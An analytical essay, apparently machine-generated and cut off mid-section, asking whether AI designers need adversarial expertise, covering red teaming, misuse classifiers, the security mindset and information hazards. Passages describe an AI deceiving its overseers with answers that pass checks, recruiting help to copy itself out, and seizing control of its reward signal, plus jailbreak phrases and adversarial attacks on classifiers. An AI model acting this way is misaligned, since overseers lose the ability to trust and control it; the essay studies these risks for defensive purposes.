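# Adversarial and conflict expertise in AI developer teams

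## The question and the terms it uses

Adversarial expertise is knowledge of how people deceive, attack or coerce others. People gain it by studying such acts, defending against them or committing them. AI companies draw on it when they decide what their systems should refuse to do. People disagree about how much of it the designers themselves should have, because knowledge that helps someone stop an attack may also help someone carry one out.

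Suppose a small company runs a chatbot that helps students with science. A user's questions about how an industrial compound reacts set off an automatic alert, and a developer has to decide whether they are homework or a step in a plan to make a weapon. Nobody on her team studied chemistry past school or knows what the early stages of such a plan look like, so she has no way to tell. Cutting the user off would probably turn away a student, but letting the user continue might help someone hurt a lot of people.

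The company is fictional, but AI providers do find it hard to tell a legitimate researcher with nuclear questions from someone who wants to build a bomb, as Axios noted in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a report on eight months of misuse of its models. The Irish Times covered the report in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), and the word "possible" in that headline suggests that even a large developer could not be certain what those users wanted.

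A developer in this position is in effect setting a policy for many people rather than judging one. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic imagines 1,000 users asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of them are curious or want to stay safe, but a few may mean harm. Claude can't check which users are which, so any answer amounts to a policy for all 1,000. Anthropic thinks Claude should probably answer, since the facts are easy to find and useful to know, but it wants Claude to refuse some other requests even if only one asker in a million could use the answer to do harm.

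The guidelines stay in words, but the reasoning fits in an inequality. Let *p* be the share of askers who mean harm, *B* the benefit of an answer to an honest asker, and *H* the harm if a dishonest one succeeds. Let *U* be the uplift, which is how much a source of help raises someone's ability to do a task compared with what they could do without it (here, the rise in a dishonest asker's chance of success). Answering then does more good than harm when

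(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *U* × *H*

For the household question, *U* is close to zero. For a weapon that could kill thousands, *H* is so large that the right-hand side can be larger even when *p* is tiny. The developer with the chemistry log can't estimate the right-hand side. A chemist could estimate *U* for her, and someone who has investigated real plots could tell her something about *p*, but these are probably two different people.

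### Three claims

The question is whether the designers of well-behaved AI systems need adversarial expertise. Answering yes can mean at least three things. The individual claim is that each designer must have it. The team claim is that someone on the developer's team must have it. The access claim is that it is enough for developers to be able to consult outsiders who have it. The individual claim implies the team claim, and the access claim contradicts both.

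The individual claim is the most demanding. It would be supported by cases where harm began with an ordinary design decision, such as who can see a user's location, and nobody thought to show that decision to a specialist even though the company employed one. A designer who doesn't notice a danger doesn't ask for help with it. The claim would be weakened if systems built by designers without the expertise withstood attack as well as those built by designers with it, once a specialist had reviewed them. Courses that leave designers no better at spotting trouble would also weaken the practical case for training everyone. Some supporters may care less about every designer learning a body of facts than about every designer having the security mindset, the habit of asking how somebody could make a system fail as well as how it should work.

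Much of the writing that leans towards the team claim is about red teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail or cause harm. The name comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think technical staff are best placed to find weaknesses in the model itself, but want policy experts, ethicists and subject specialists to work beside them. They cite research in which most company employees who did red teaming had a limited grounding in language, culture, history, law or ethics. Titus and Russell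 (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, would combine knowledge of attack, defence and ethics inside the design process, so that developers don't rely only on outside oversight.

Both papers are proposals. One could test the claim that a team needs its own specialist by comparing companies that have the expertise in-house with companies that only consult outside experts. The claim would be stronger if in-house teams caught problems that consultants missed or caught too late, and weaker if both did equally well. A case where colleagues ignored a specialist's warnings would not refute it, because the claim is that a specialist is necessary, not that having one is sufficient.

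Evidence for the access claim would be outside advice that arrived in time and changed the design. *Building safeguards for Claude* gives a modest example. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, on how its models should respond to people who talk about self-harm, and passed what it learned to its training team. Evidence against the claim would be cases where developers could easily have reached an outside expert but didn't know they had anything to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to think consultation is enough in every area, since both have advertised jobs for weapons specialists (Semafor, *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse*, 2026).

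The answer may differ by subject. A private company can hire someone who has spent ten years investigating fraud, but it can't easily gain classified nuclear knowledge through hiring.

### Recognising an attack and carrying one out

Recognition knowledge is enough to notice and judge an attack, a lie or a threat, while operational knowledge is enough to carry out the attack, tell the lie or commit the violent act. For example, a bank clerk can learn in an afternoon to spot a forged note by feeling the paper, tilting the note to the light and looking for the features that forgers tend to get wrong. She has recognition knowledge of forgery, but she lacks the operational knowledge to print a passable note, which the bank doesn't need her to have.

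The distinction affects how plausible the three claims are. Saying that every designer should be able to recognise common kinds of fraud is a fairly mild demand, but somebody who argues for it can easily sound as though they were saying that every designer should be able to commit fraud, which is a much stronger demand.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes an attempt to share the knowledge needed to recognize worrying conversations about nuclear weapons while withholding the rest. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. The agency then drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned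 the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the agency could not share its secrets, they checked the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the 300 prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones, a small sample for a claim about false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would still get through 80 of them without a mistake about 45% of the time. In real use, the classifier flagged harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step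 that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified these as discussion of the news. The classifier is still a real success for the access claim, but a less clear one than the test scores suggest.

In this example, Anthropic's engineers needed only recognition knowledge because people at the agency knew much more, and probably no one could have written a good list of indicators without that deeper knowledge. A developer who settles for recognition knowledge may only be moving the operational knowledge to another organization. Recognition knowledge can also do harm, since a forger could use a clerk's checklist to learn which features to get right.

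### Who breaks the rules

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two adversaries that a designer may face. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who deliberately instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, such as by helping with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, although it has the information that they are wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias that the system picked up in training. Misuse and misalignment can occur together, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers.

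For either adversary, a developer would start by writing a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what means. Security services have long done this for human attackers. NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance*, from the British government's authority on protective security, treats a threat as a hostile actor's intent and capability, and a risk as the likelihood and impact of what that actor might do. The developer then chooses safeguards, measures that keep an AI system from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers.

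Expertise about one adversary may not carry over to the other. Someone who has spent years dealing with con artists knows what they want and fear, but may know nothing useful about a system that produces false answers because training happened to reward them. However, Shah and colleagues do borrow from human security by treating the AI system as an untrusted insider and limiting what it can access. Work on one problem may also make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

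### Where the knowledge sits

All of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect people or to harm them. Anthropic's guidelines give the example of the tactics adults use to prey on children, which a worried parent and an offender might both ask about. Spreading such knowledge creates an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The size of the hazard depends a good deal on where the knowledge is held.

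People with adversarial or conflict expertise can use judgement, ask why someone wants to know something, and refuse to tell them. They can also sell what they know or reveal it by accident. Insider risk is the risk that a trusted member of staff misuses access or knowledge. NPSA counts as an insider anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. The word "previously" is important for specialists because a weapons chemist who resigns keeps her expertise even if she loses her passwords the same day.

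A document cannot control who reads it, and anyone who can open it can copy it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where a competent reader needs only the general idea to cause harm. He adds attention hazards, where the information is already public and the harm comes from pointing out the part that matters. A good threat model is a clear example of an attention hazard, because it saves an attacker from searching for the most promising route. Locking the document away is also risky, as Bostrom points out, because an obvious attempt at concealment shows an adversary that there is something worth finding.

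Knowledge in a model is harder to classify. A chatbot that has learned something dangerous can explain it to every user who gets past the safeguards, and a thief who copies the model gets all of that knowledge. Experts have warned that training a model to recognise weapons data gives it access to that information, according to The News International's *Anthropic bolsters ‘responsible AI’ guardrails against chemical and explosive threat risks*. How much this adds depends on which model is trained and what it had already learned from its general training text. A separate classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" reveals far less than a chatbot, though a persistent user might still work out where the line is by testing it. Shah and colleagues say that researchers have not yet found a technical way to remove a dangerous capability, and that removing it may also damage useful abilities.

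### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence on the three claims comes from experiments on people, trials in which people attack or audit AI systems, interviews with developers, and case reports. Theoretical arguments can help predict an effect, but not measure its size.

Experiments can isolate the effect of training or experience on skills such as spotting lies. But their participants are seldom AI developers, and an hour in a laboratory is a poor substitute for two years of work on a product. Trials on AI systems are closer to developers' actual work, but a failed attack is weak evidence that the system is safe. Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that outsiders can't cause harm with a system if the company's own testers can't, since an outsider may put in much more effort. To compensate, they would give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. For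 much the same reason, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats red teaming as a single phase of testing.

Interviews can reveal how teams work in practice, including things that no company would publish, but interviewees often argue that their own skills are essential. Case reports describe events that actually happened, but the public sees them only if someone chooses to release them. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* that when Anthropic published its September 2026 report, it said no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The lack of earlier public reports is therefore weak evidence about how often such attempts took place. People also write up disasters more readily than flaws that a specialist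 caught before release, so published cases can make expertise look more necessary or less effective than it is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, recommends layering several methods for managing risk. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights threat modelling, tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting among them. Layering helps when the methods have different blind spots. The most direct evidence on the three claims would come from comparing several teams building the same kind of system, some with adversarial expertise among the designers, some with one specialist and some with only a phone number to call, and counting the harm over a long period of real use. Layering doesn't provide that comparison, which would be slow and very expensive, and for the worst harms nobody would want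 to run it to the end.

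## Theoretical arguments that designers need to understand attack and deception

The argument that decent people need to know about evil is much older than computers. Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine diplomat, wrote *The Prince* in about 1513. In chapter 15 he warned that a man who tries to act well in everything will come to ruin among so many who don't. A prince who wants to keep his position must therefore learn how to do wrong, and use that knowledge or not as necessity requires. In chapter 18 he added that a prince must be like a lion to frighten wolves and like a fox to spot the traps a lion would walk into. Spotting traps takes only recognition knowledge, but Machiavelli also wanted the prince to know how to deceive, and in the same chapter he admired how well Pope Alexander VI lied.

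Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, asked only for knowledge of deception. In a passage of *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) that *Describing Machiavel* quotes, he thanked Machiavelli for writing about what men do instead of what they ought to do. Bacon thought nobody could follow the Bible's instruction to Christians to be as wise as serpents and as innocent as doves without knowing exactly how the serpent behaves, and he wrote that without this knowledge "virtue lieth open and unfenced".

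Machiavelli and Bacon were thinking of people who face their enemies in person. An AI designer is closer to a locksmith, who is absent when a burglar tries the lock. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, who had come to London for an American lock company, picked two locks that the British public believed were unpickable. He opened Chubb's "detector" lock in less than half an hour. The Bramah lock had been in its maker's shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it in 16 days, as Churchill (2015) recounts in *The spectacle of security*.

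People then argued about whether to discuss such weaknesses in public. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), argued for discussing them because burglars already knew more about picking locks than a book could teach them, so secrecy kept only honest buyers uninformed. They made the same point about London's milk, which milkmen knew how to water down before newspapers explained the practice to customers.

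Hobbs had an interest in this, since he sold locks that competed with the ones he picked. His own feat also casts doubt on the claim that burglars already knew, because he had the Bramah lock to himself for 16 days and kept an instrument in the keyhole throughout. According to a note in a later edition of the treatise, the Bramah firm replied that Hobbs's best workman had failed to pick one of its ordinary locks. If that is true, London's burglars probably couldn't pick one either.

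Churchill found that the lock-picking contests of the 1850s improved lock design less than many firms had expected. One journalist remarked that housebreakers took little interest, because a crowbar opened an expensive lock as easily as a cheap one. A dispute from 1854 offers slight evidence of a benefit. When Chubb's foreman picked one of Hobbs's cheaper locks, Hobbs replied that he had already announced and corrected the fault, though we have only his word for this. The locksmiths had adversarial expertise, but much of it concerned picking, which burglars seldom used.

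### Five premises

The modern argument about AI systems comes apart into five premises.

1. An AI system will have to deal with people, and perhaps with other AI systems, that deceive, attack or coerce.
2. The system stays open to an attack unless somebody designs it to resist that attack.
3. Nobody can design a system to resist an attack without understanding the attack.
4. The people who need this understanding are the system's own designers.
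5. The same understanding helps designers to keep the AI system itself from becoming an adversary.

Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects premise 4 ends up with the access claim. Premise 4 is compatible with either the individual claim or the team claim.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists people who might build a harmful AI system on purpose, including armies, governments, criminals, doomsday cults and safety researchers who want to secure their funding. The paper doesn't estimate how many such people there are or what they could do, so designers can't use the list to decide which of them to plan for. But the premise requires only a few such people, and the misuse Anthropic has reported is enough to establish it for human users.

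For premise 2, the best evidence comes from ordinary software. *Security Mindset*, a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong by a practitioner who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, argues that a system not designed to withstand a certain kind of failure is vulnerable to it, although its owners may be lucky and never trigger it. Developers therefore had to supply three "abuser stories" with every new feature, each describing a way to misuse it. For example, a customer might try to get a refund by paying minus 100 dollars.

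The same post contains a good counterexample. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, used to be a common way to break into computers. They disappeared from web applications because web developers stopped handling memory directly, so most people who build websites today are safe from an attack they may never have heard of. For roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications, the practitioner found similar fixes, which make it impossible for a developer to introduce the weakness. Somebody had to understand buffer overflows to build the safer tools, but that person could work for another company and in another decade. Premise 2 holds only if "somebody" can include people the designers will never meet. AI developers don't yet have a tool that prevents them from training a chatbot that users can talk into breaking its rules, and the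 practitioner doubted that such restrictions would suit most AI research.

### How much a designer has to understand

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, in which "understanding" can mean very different things. In 2008 Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, described the security mindset in an essay. One of his examples was SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables so that they can prove a theft, because it contains a code that identifies the owner. When Schneier heard of it, he thought that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. He didn't need to know anything about burglary to think of this. He added that people with the security mindset don't have to exploit the weaknesses they find, and that it is much easier to teach someone the facts of a field than to teach this way of thinking. If he is right, a course on attack techniques teaches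 designers facts about attacks without giving them the security mindset.

The same year, Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed a problem that took even less knowledge to prevent. Companies were sending automatic emails from an invented address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The senders could have avoided this without imagining any attack, by fixing the odd address even though it looked harmless.

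Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, drew a finer distinction in a 2017 dialogue, between "ordinary paranoia" and the "security mindset". People with ordinary paranoia imagine attacks and block them one by one. People with the security mindset try to reduce the number of things that have to be true for the system to be safe. If a website keeps its users' passwords in a file, someone with ordinary paranoia would encrypt the file, which works as long as a thief doesn't also find the key. Someone with the security mindset would try to avoid storing the passwords at all. The website could keep only a scrambled version of each, which is enough to check a password someone types in but is very hard to turn back into the password.

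*Security Mindset* gives an example of ordinary paranoia failing. An organisation commissioned a test attack on its website every year, and the practitioner always got in through the same weakness. The organisation had added filters against the exact attacks in the previous report, but it needed to change how the site displayed text from users. AI developers face a similar temptation when somebody publishes a phrase that makes a chatbot break its rules, because blocking the phrase is quick.

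The practitioner doesn't think designers can skip the particular attacks and learn only the general principle, and recommends keeping long lists of attacks even though they make poor filters. The software industry had to see many examples of this weakness before people understood what a proper fix looked like. I think this is the best reason to believe that the security mindset can't fully replace adversarial expertise. But it is a reason for the field to collect examples, and most designers could start from the fix.

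### What a cooperator has to know

The prisoner's dilemma helps to distinguish recognising an attack from being able to carry one out. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose they play ten rounds, each using one of three strategies. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, a constant defector always defects, and tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The table gives the total score of the strategy on the left against each opponent.

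| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 50 | 14 | 10 |

The constant defector earns 50 points against the unconditional cooperator, which gets nothing. Against tit for tat, it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit for tat gets nothing in the first round and finishes with 9.

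Now imagine a large population in which players meet at random. If it contains only unconditional cooperators and constant defectors, the defectors do better whatever the mixture, since they score 50 where a cooperator would score 30, and 10 where a cooperator would score 0. If instead a share *q* of the players use tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat does better on average when

30*q* + 9(1 − *q*) > 14*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

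which holds as soon as *q* is more than 1/17, or about 6%. Cooperation can pay even when most players are hostile, but only for players who notice defection and answer it.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat defects only when its opponent has just defected. It never plans or disguises a betrayal, so the game doesn't show that a cooperator must be skilled at defecting. For a company that runs a chatbot, the equivalent of defecting in return might be closing a user's account.

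Players in this game need no skill to recognize defection, because each sees exactly what the other did. Outside the game, a fraudster takes care to look cooperative, and an honest customer can look like a fraudster. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and one misreads the other's first move as a defection. The player who made the mistake defects in round 2, the other retaliates in round 3, and they take turns defecting until the end. Together they earn 51 points instead of the 60 they would have earned without that one mistake. The game therefore supports knowing how to recognize defection accurately, but not general suspicion.

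Tit for tat also has a weakness. A player who knows that round 10 is the last can cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32 points instead of 30 and leaves no round for the opponent to retaliate. To find this weakness in advance, a designer has to look at the strategy from the exploiter's side. In this game, that takes a minute's thought and no experience of exploiting others. Finding the weaknesses in a real product might require someone who has spent years looking for them, but this game is too simple to show whether it does.

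Pistono and Yampolskiy noted that security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, whereas AI safety had produced hundreds of papers on safe machines and, to their knowledge, none on how to design a malevolent one. They set out to fill that gap. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, published in The Conversation, Yampolskiy compared the work to that of medical researchers, who study how diseases arise and spread in order to fight them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but criminals, unlike viruses, can read the published research.

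Much of the paper's guidance reverses standard safety advice. Somebody who wanted a dangerous system would release it onto the internet without testing, put it in charge of critical infrastructure, keep experts from overseeing the project and keep the code secret. The paper omits any details that would help a malicious actor, are not obvious and could not be fixed quickly. That was sensible given the information hazard, but it makes the paper a weaker example of what it recommends. A designer who already knows the safety advice learns little from seeing it reversed, and the omitted details are the ones most likely to teach her something. Researchers who deliberately train deceptive models and then try to detect the deception can offer firmer evidence.

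### Conflict without a villain

Studying attacks prepares a designer for people who break rules, but agents can also end up in a ruinous conflict when nobody has broken any. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers this problem for AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. He calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred, and asks why rational agents would get into one. His answer builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war.

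One cause is private information that an agent can't or won't reveal. Suppose two companies leave a dispute over £100 to their AI agents, and going to court would cost each side £20. Company B has either a strong case, with a 70% chance of winning, or a weak one, with a 30% chance, and company A can't tell which. With a strong case B expects £50 from going to court (£70 less costs), so it will settle for £50 but no less. With a weak case it will settle for £10. If A offers £50, B accepts either way and A keeps £50. If A offers £10, a weak B accepts and A keeps £90, but a strong B goes to court and A can expect only £10. Let *s* be the chance that B's case is strong. The low offer is better for A when

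90(1 − *s*) + 10*s* > 50

which means whenever *s* is below one half. If *s* is 25%, a rational A makes the low offer, and one time in four the two companies go to court and waste £40 between them. Nobody lied or made a threat. Had B been able to prove that its case was strong, they could have split the money 55 to 45 and both done better than in court.

Another cause of conflict is that agents can't always make binding promises. A country may attack a neighbour it expects to grow stronger, because the neighbour can't bind itself not to use that strength later. Agents can also make incompatible commitments, as when each side vows to accept no less than 60% of what is in dispute before it knows what the other has vowed.

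These causes interact in ways that an expert on fraud or hacking would have no particular reason to know about. A designer might let an agent make binding promises so that others will trust it. The same ability lets the agent make binding threats, and Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead to more threats and greater losses overall. One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal. The designer builds the agent to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as running a simulation of clouds, exactly as it would respond to a threat against what its owner cares about. If a blackmailer makes the harmless threat instead and carries it out, nobody gets hurt.

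Designers can also create hostile agents by accident. Clifton points out that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting an opponent even if this also lowers its own payoff. The prisoner's dilemma scores show how this could happen. The constant defector wins 50 to 0 and 14 to 9 and draws 10 to 10 against another defector, while tit for tat never wins a match. A developer who ranked agents by matches won would therefore choose the defector, although two defectors earn 10 points each when they play each other and two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. This gives some support to the individual claim, because choosing how to rank agents looks like a routine technical decision, and a developer unfamiliar with these ideas might not think to ask anyone about it.

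These arguments are about idealised agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Real AI systems may behave quite differently. The arguments are still a reason to count the theory of conflict as part of adversarial expertise, at least for teams whose systems will bargain with others.

### Who needs the knowledge

Premise 4 is that the designers themselves need to understand attack and deception. This may not be enough, because people are poor judges of their own defences. The Bramah firm offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick the lock in its window, but only one person tried before Hobbs, so the lock's long survival was weak evidence that it was secure.

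*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, gives a modern case. A photograph of a cat can be altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier becomes 99% confident that it shows guacamole. Carlini tested a defence against this trick that its inventors had published at a leading security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary images right. When he ran the inventors' own test attack, the accuracy went up, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code so that the attack pushed in the opposite direction, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

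The inventors were writing about this kind of attack, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain the mistake. They saw an odd result and found an argument for why it made sense. An outsider broke the defence with little effort, which supports the access claim, but he did so after publication, and a commercial product could already have caused harm by then.

*Security Mindset* gives some support to the team claim. The practitioner found it difficult to develop the habit in most software engineers, but found that one or two security "champions" in a team greatly improved the chances of success. This is one person's recollection, with no count of teams or defects. The practitioner also thought that the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was how much its leaders supported security work, including with money and threats. One company, for example, threatened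 to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. Champions may therefore achieve little if managers ignore them.

### Whether training is a contest with an enemy

Premise 5 extends the argument from hostile users to the AI system itself, and it is the most disputed of the five. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, attacked it in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. Computer security deals with intelligent opponents who search for flaws. Pope argued that developers training a model usually face no such opponent, because the mathematics that governs training isn't trying to outwit anyone. He accepted that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be appropriate, but he thought that mindset was a poor guide to training a model well.

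Pope and others who share his view also argue that intuitions from security lead to false predictions about neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Changing a single bit can crash an ordinary program, but removing some of a neural network's internal numbers at random often does little harm. Some also complain that the incentives in security work favor warnings, because people forget a warning about a danger that never appears, but an expert who dismisses a real danger looks foolish. They want to give credit only to people who can demonstrate a failure in a working system.

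The disagreement is partly about what "security mindset" means. Pope took it to mean that intuitions from computer security are good predictors of which alignment research will prove hard or valuable. Schneier meant the habit of asking how something could fail, which he also applied outside computing, for example to mail-order ants. One can reject the claim about intuitions and still keep the habit.

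Training searches for a model that scores well on the developers' chosen measure, and it may find one that scores well for reasons nobody wanted. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to teach the agent to behave. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. No enemy put that flaw there, but somebody who asked how the plan could go wrong would be more likely to find it before building anything. How much this should worry developers depends on how many of the measures they might choose would lead to a hostile model. Pope thinks the danger has shrunk, because large models have already learned from their general training how to interpret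 incomplete instructions sensibly. His critics think that most measures would still fail to produce the behaviour developers intend.

A network's tolerance of random damage is weak evidence that it can withstand attack. A network can keep working after it loses some of its parameters and still mistake a cat for guacamole when someone deliberately alters the image. Carlini also argues that adversarial thinking is useful where there is no adversary, because it helps estimate the worst case. If someone tries and fails to make a model deceive its users, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance. This holds only if the attacker tries hard and can create any conditions that could arise by chance. A successful attack doesn't show that a failure is likely, because a determined attacker may find failures that would never otherwise occur, and a team that fixes them all could neglect likelier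 ones.

Carlini's advice to alignment researchers unexpectedly gives Pope some support. Carlini said his field had made very limited progress on protecting image classifiers after more than 9,000 papers in ten years, so alignment researchers should try to choose problems that don't require them to solve that one first. A developer needs to know a fair amount about attacks to identify those problems.

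## Theoretical arguments that such knowledge increases the risk of misuse

Adversarial expertise is dual-use, so giving it to developers carries risks. A developer could misuse it, a thief could copy her notes, or she could publish a paper that helps an attacker. People who make this argument can accept that most developers are decent and that the knowledge is useful for defence, but they think it sometimes adds more harm than it prevents. How often this happens depends on the kind of knowledge, how many people have it and whether anyone can build a defence.

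### How true information does harm

Bostrom catalogues information hazards without estimating how common or serious they are. Besides the data, idea and attention hazards, the most relevant type here is the enemy hazard, in which an adversary becomes more dangerous by obtaining information. Bostrom's main example is military research, where spies can steal the blueprints for a country's new weapon and its soldiers then face that weapon in the next war. He suggests that the United States might do better not to develop weapons that disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its enemies do. By the same reasoning, the company with the most popular chatbot has the most to lose from a new way of attacking chatbots, even if its own staff invented it.

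Bostrom also considers a country whose secrets leak, so that it can't stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals. Faster research wouldn't lengthen its lead, but it would give both the country and its rivals more destructive weapons sooner. A red team that discovers attacks years before criminals would have found them runs a similar risk, unless it can keep the attacks secret or fix the weaknesses first.

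Sometimes a defender's worry is enough to make others consider using a weapon. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. They say that Japan similarly took other powers' public renunciation of biological weapons as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful.

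People can also be in danger because of what they know. After Stalin's wife killed herself in 1932, officials said she had died of appendicitis. According to Bostrom, two doctors who refused to sign the false certificate were later executed. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon has reason to bribe or threaten a specialist who knows how to get it, however honest she is.

Bostrom still thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of knowing are so large. Where a response is necessary, people can put less effort into discovering certain things, which is less drastic than censorship. He also warns that secrecy tends to benefit those who know the secret. For a developer, this means that the people who know most about attacks shouldn't be the only ones who decide what to hide.

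### Who gains more from sharing

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing research will help attackers or defenders more. The same question applies to knowledge that leaks or that spreads inside a company.

How much the knowledge helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained it anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, and on whether they can understand and use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A state's weapons laboratory may need no help, and a complete amateur may not be able to follow the paper. Lewis and colleagues conclude that easily discovered knowledge is fairly safe to share when the only likely attackers are a few experts, but can be risky when there are many unskilled ones.

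Defenders may also have known already. If they didn't, the value of telling them depends on how many people will then work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

There is a reasonable case for publishing a software flaw once the company has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that the company can send it to users over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection than it seems to.

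Published flaws are harder to fix in locks than in software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. He said there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and every building would have had to change its locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the customs of computer security, where flaws are easier to fix.

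Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is worse still, because a blueprint for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Decades of work have not produced a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, so a scientist who publishes a way to make such a virus more dangerous can't distribute a fix to everyone.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers had borrowed arguments about openness from software. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, researchers who released similar models replied that openness makes systems safer. But people who misuse AI often exploit habits that others can't easily change. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude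 that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse will often make people less safe overall.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once, but it cannot do this for a model that people have already downloaded. A defence may also stop the attack its inventors had in mind but leave the weakness in place, as Carlini's work on image classifiers suggests.

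### What teams in each field should do with a flaw

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests. In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) considers what should happen when somebody finds a way past this screening. In ordinary computer security, the finder often tells the company about the flaw and sets a date for publishing it. The US cybersecurity agency may publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the company, whether or not a patch exists.

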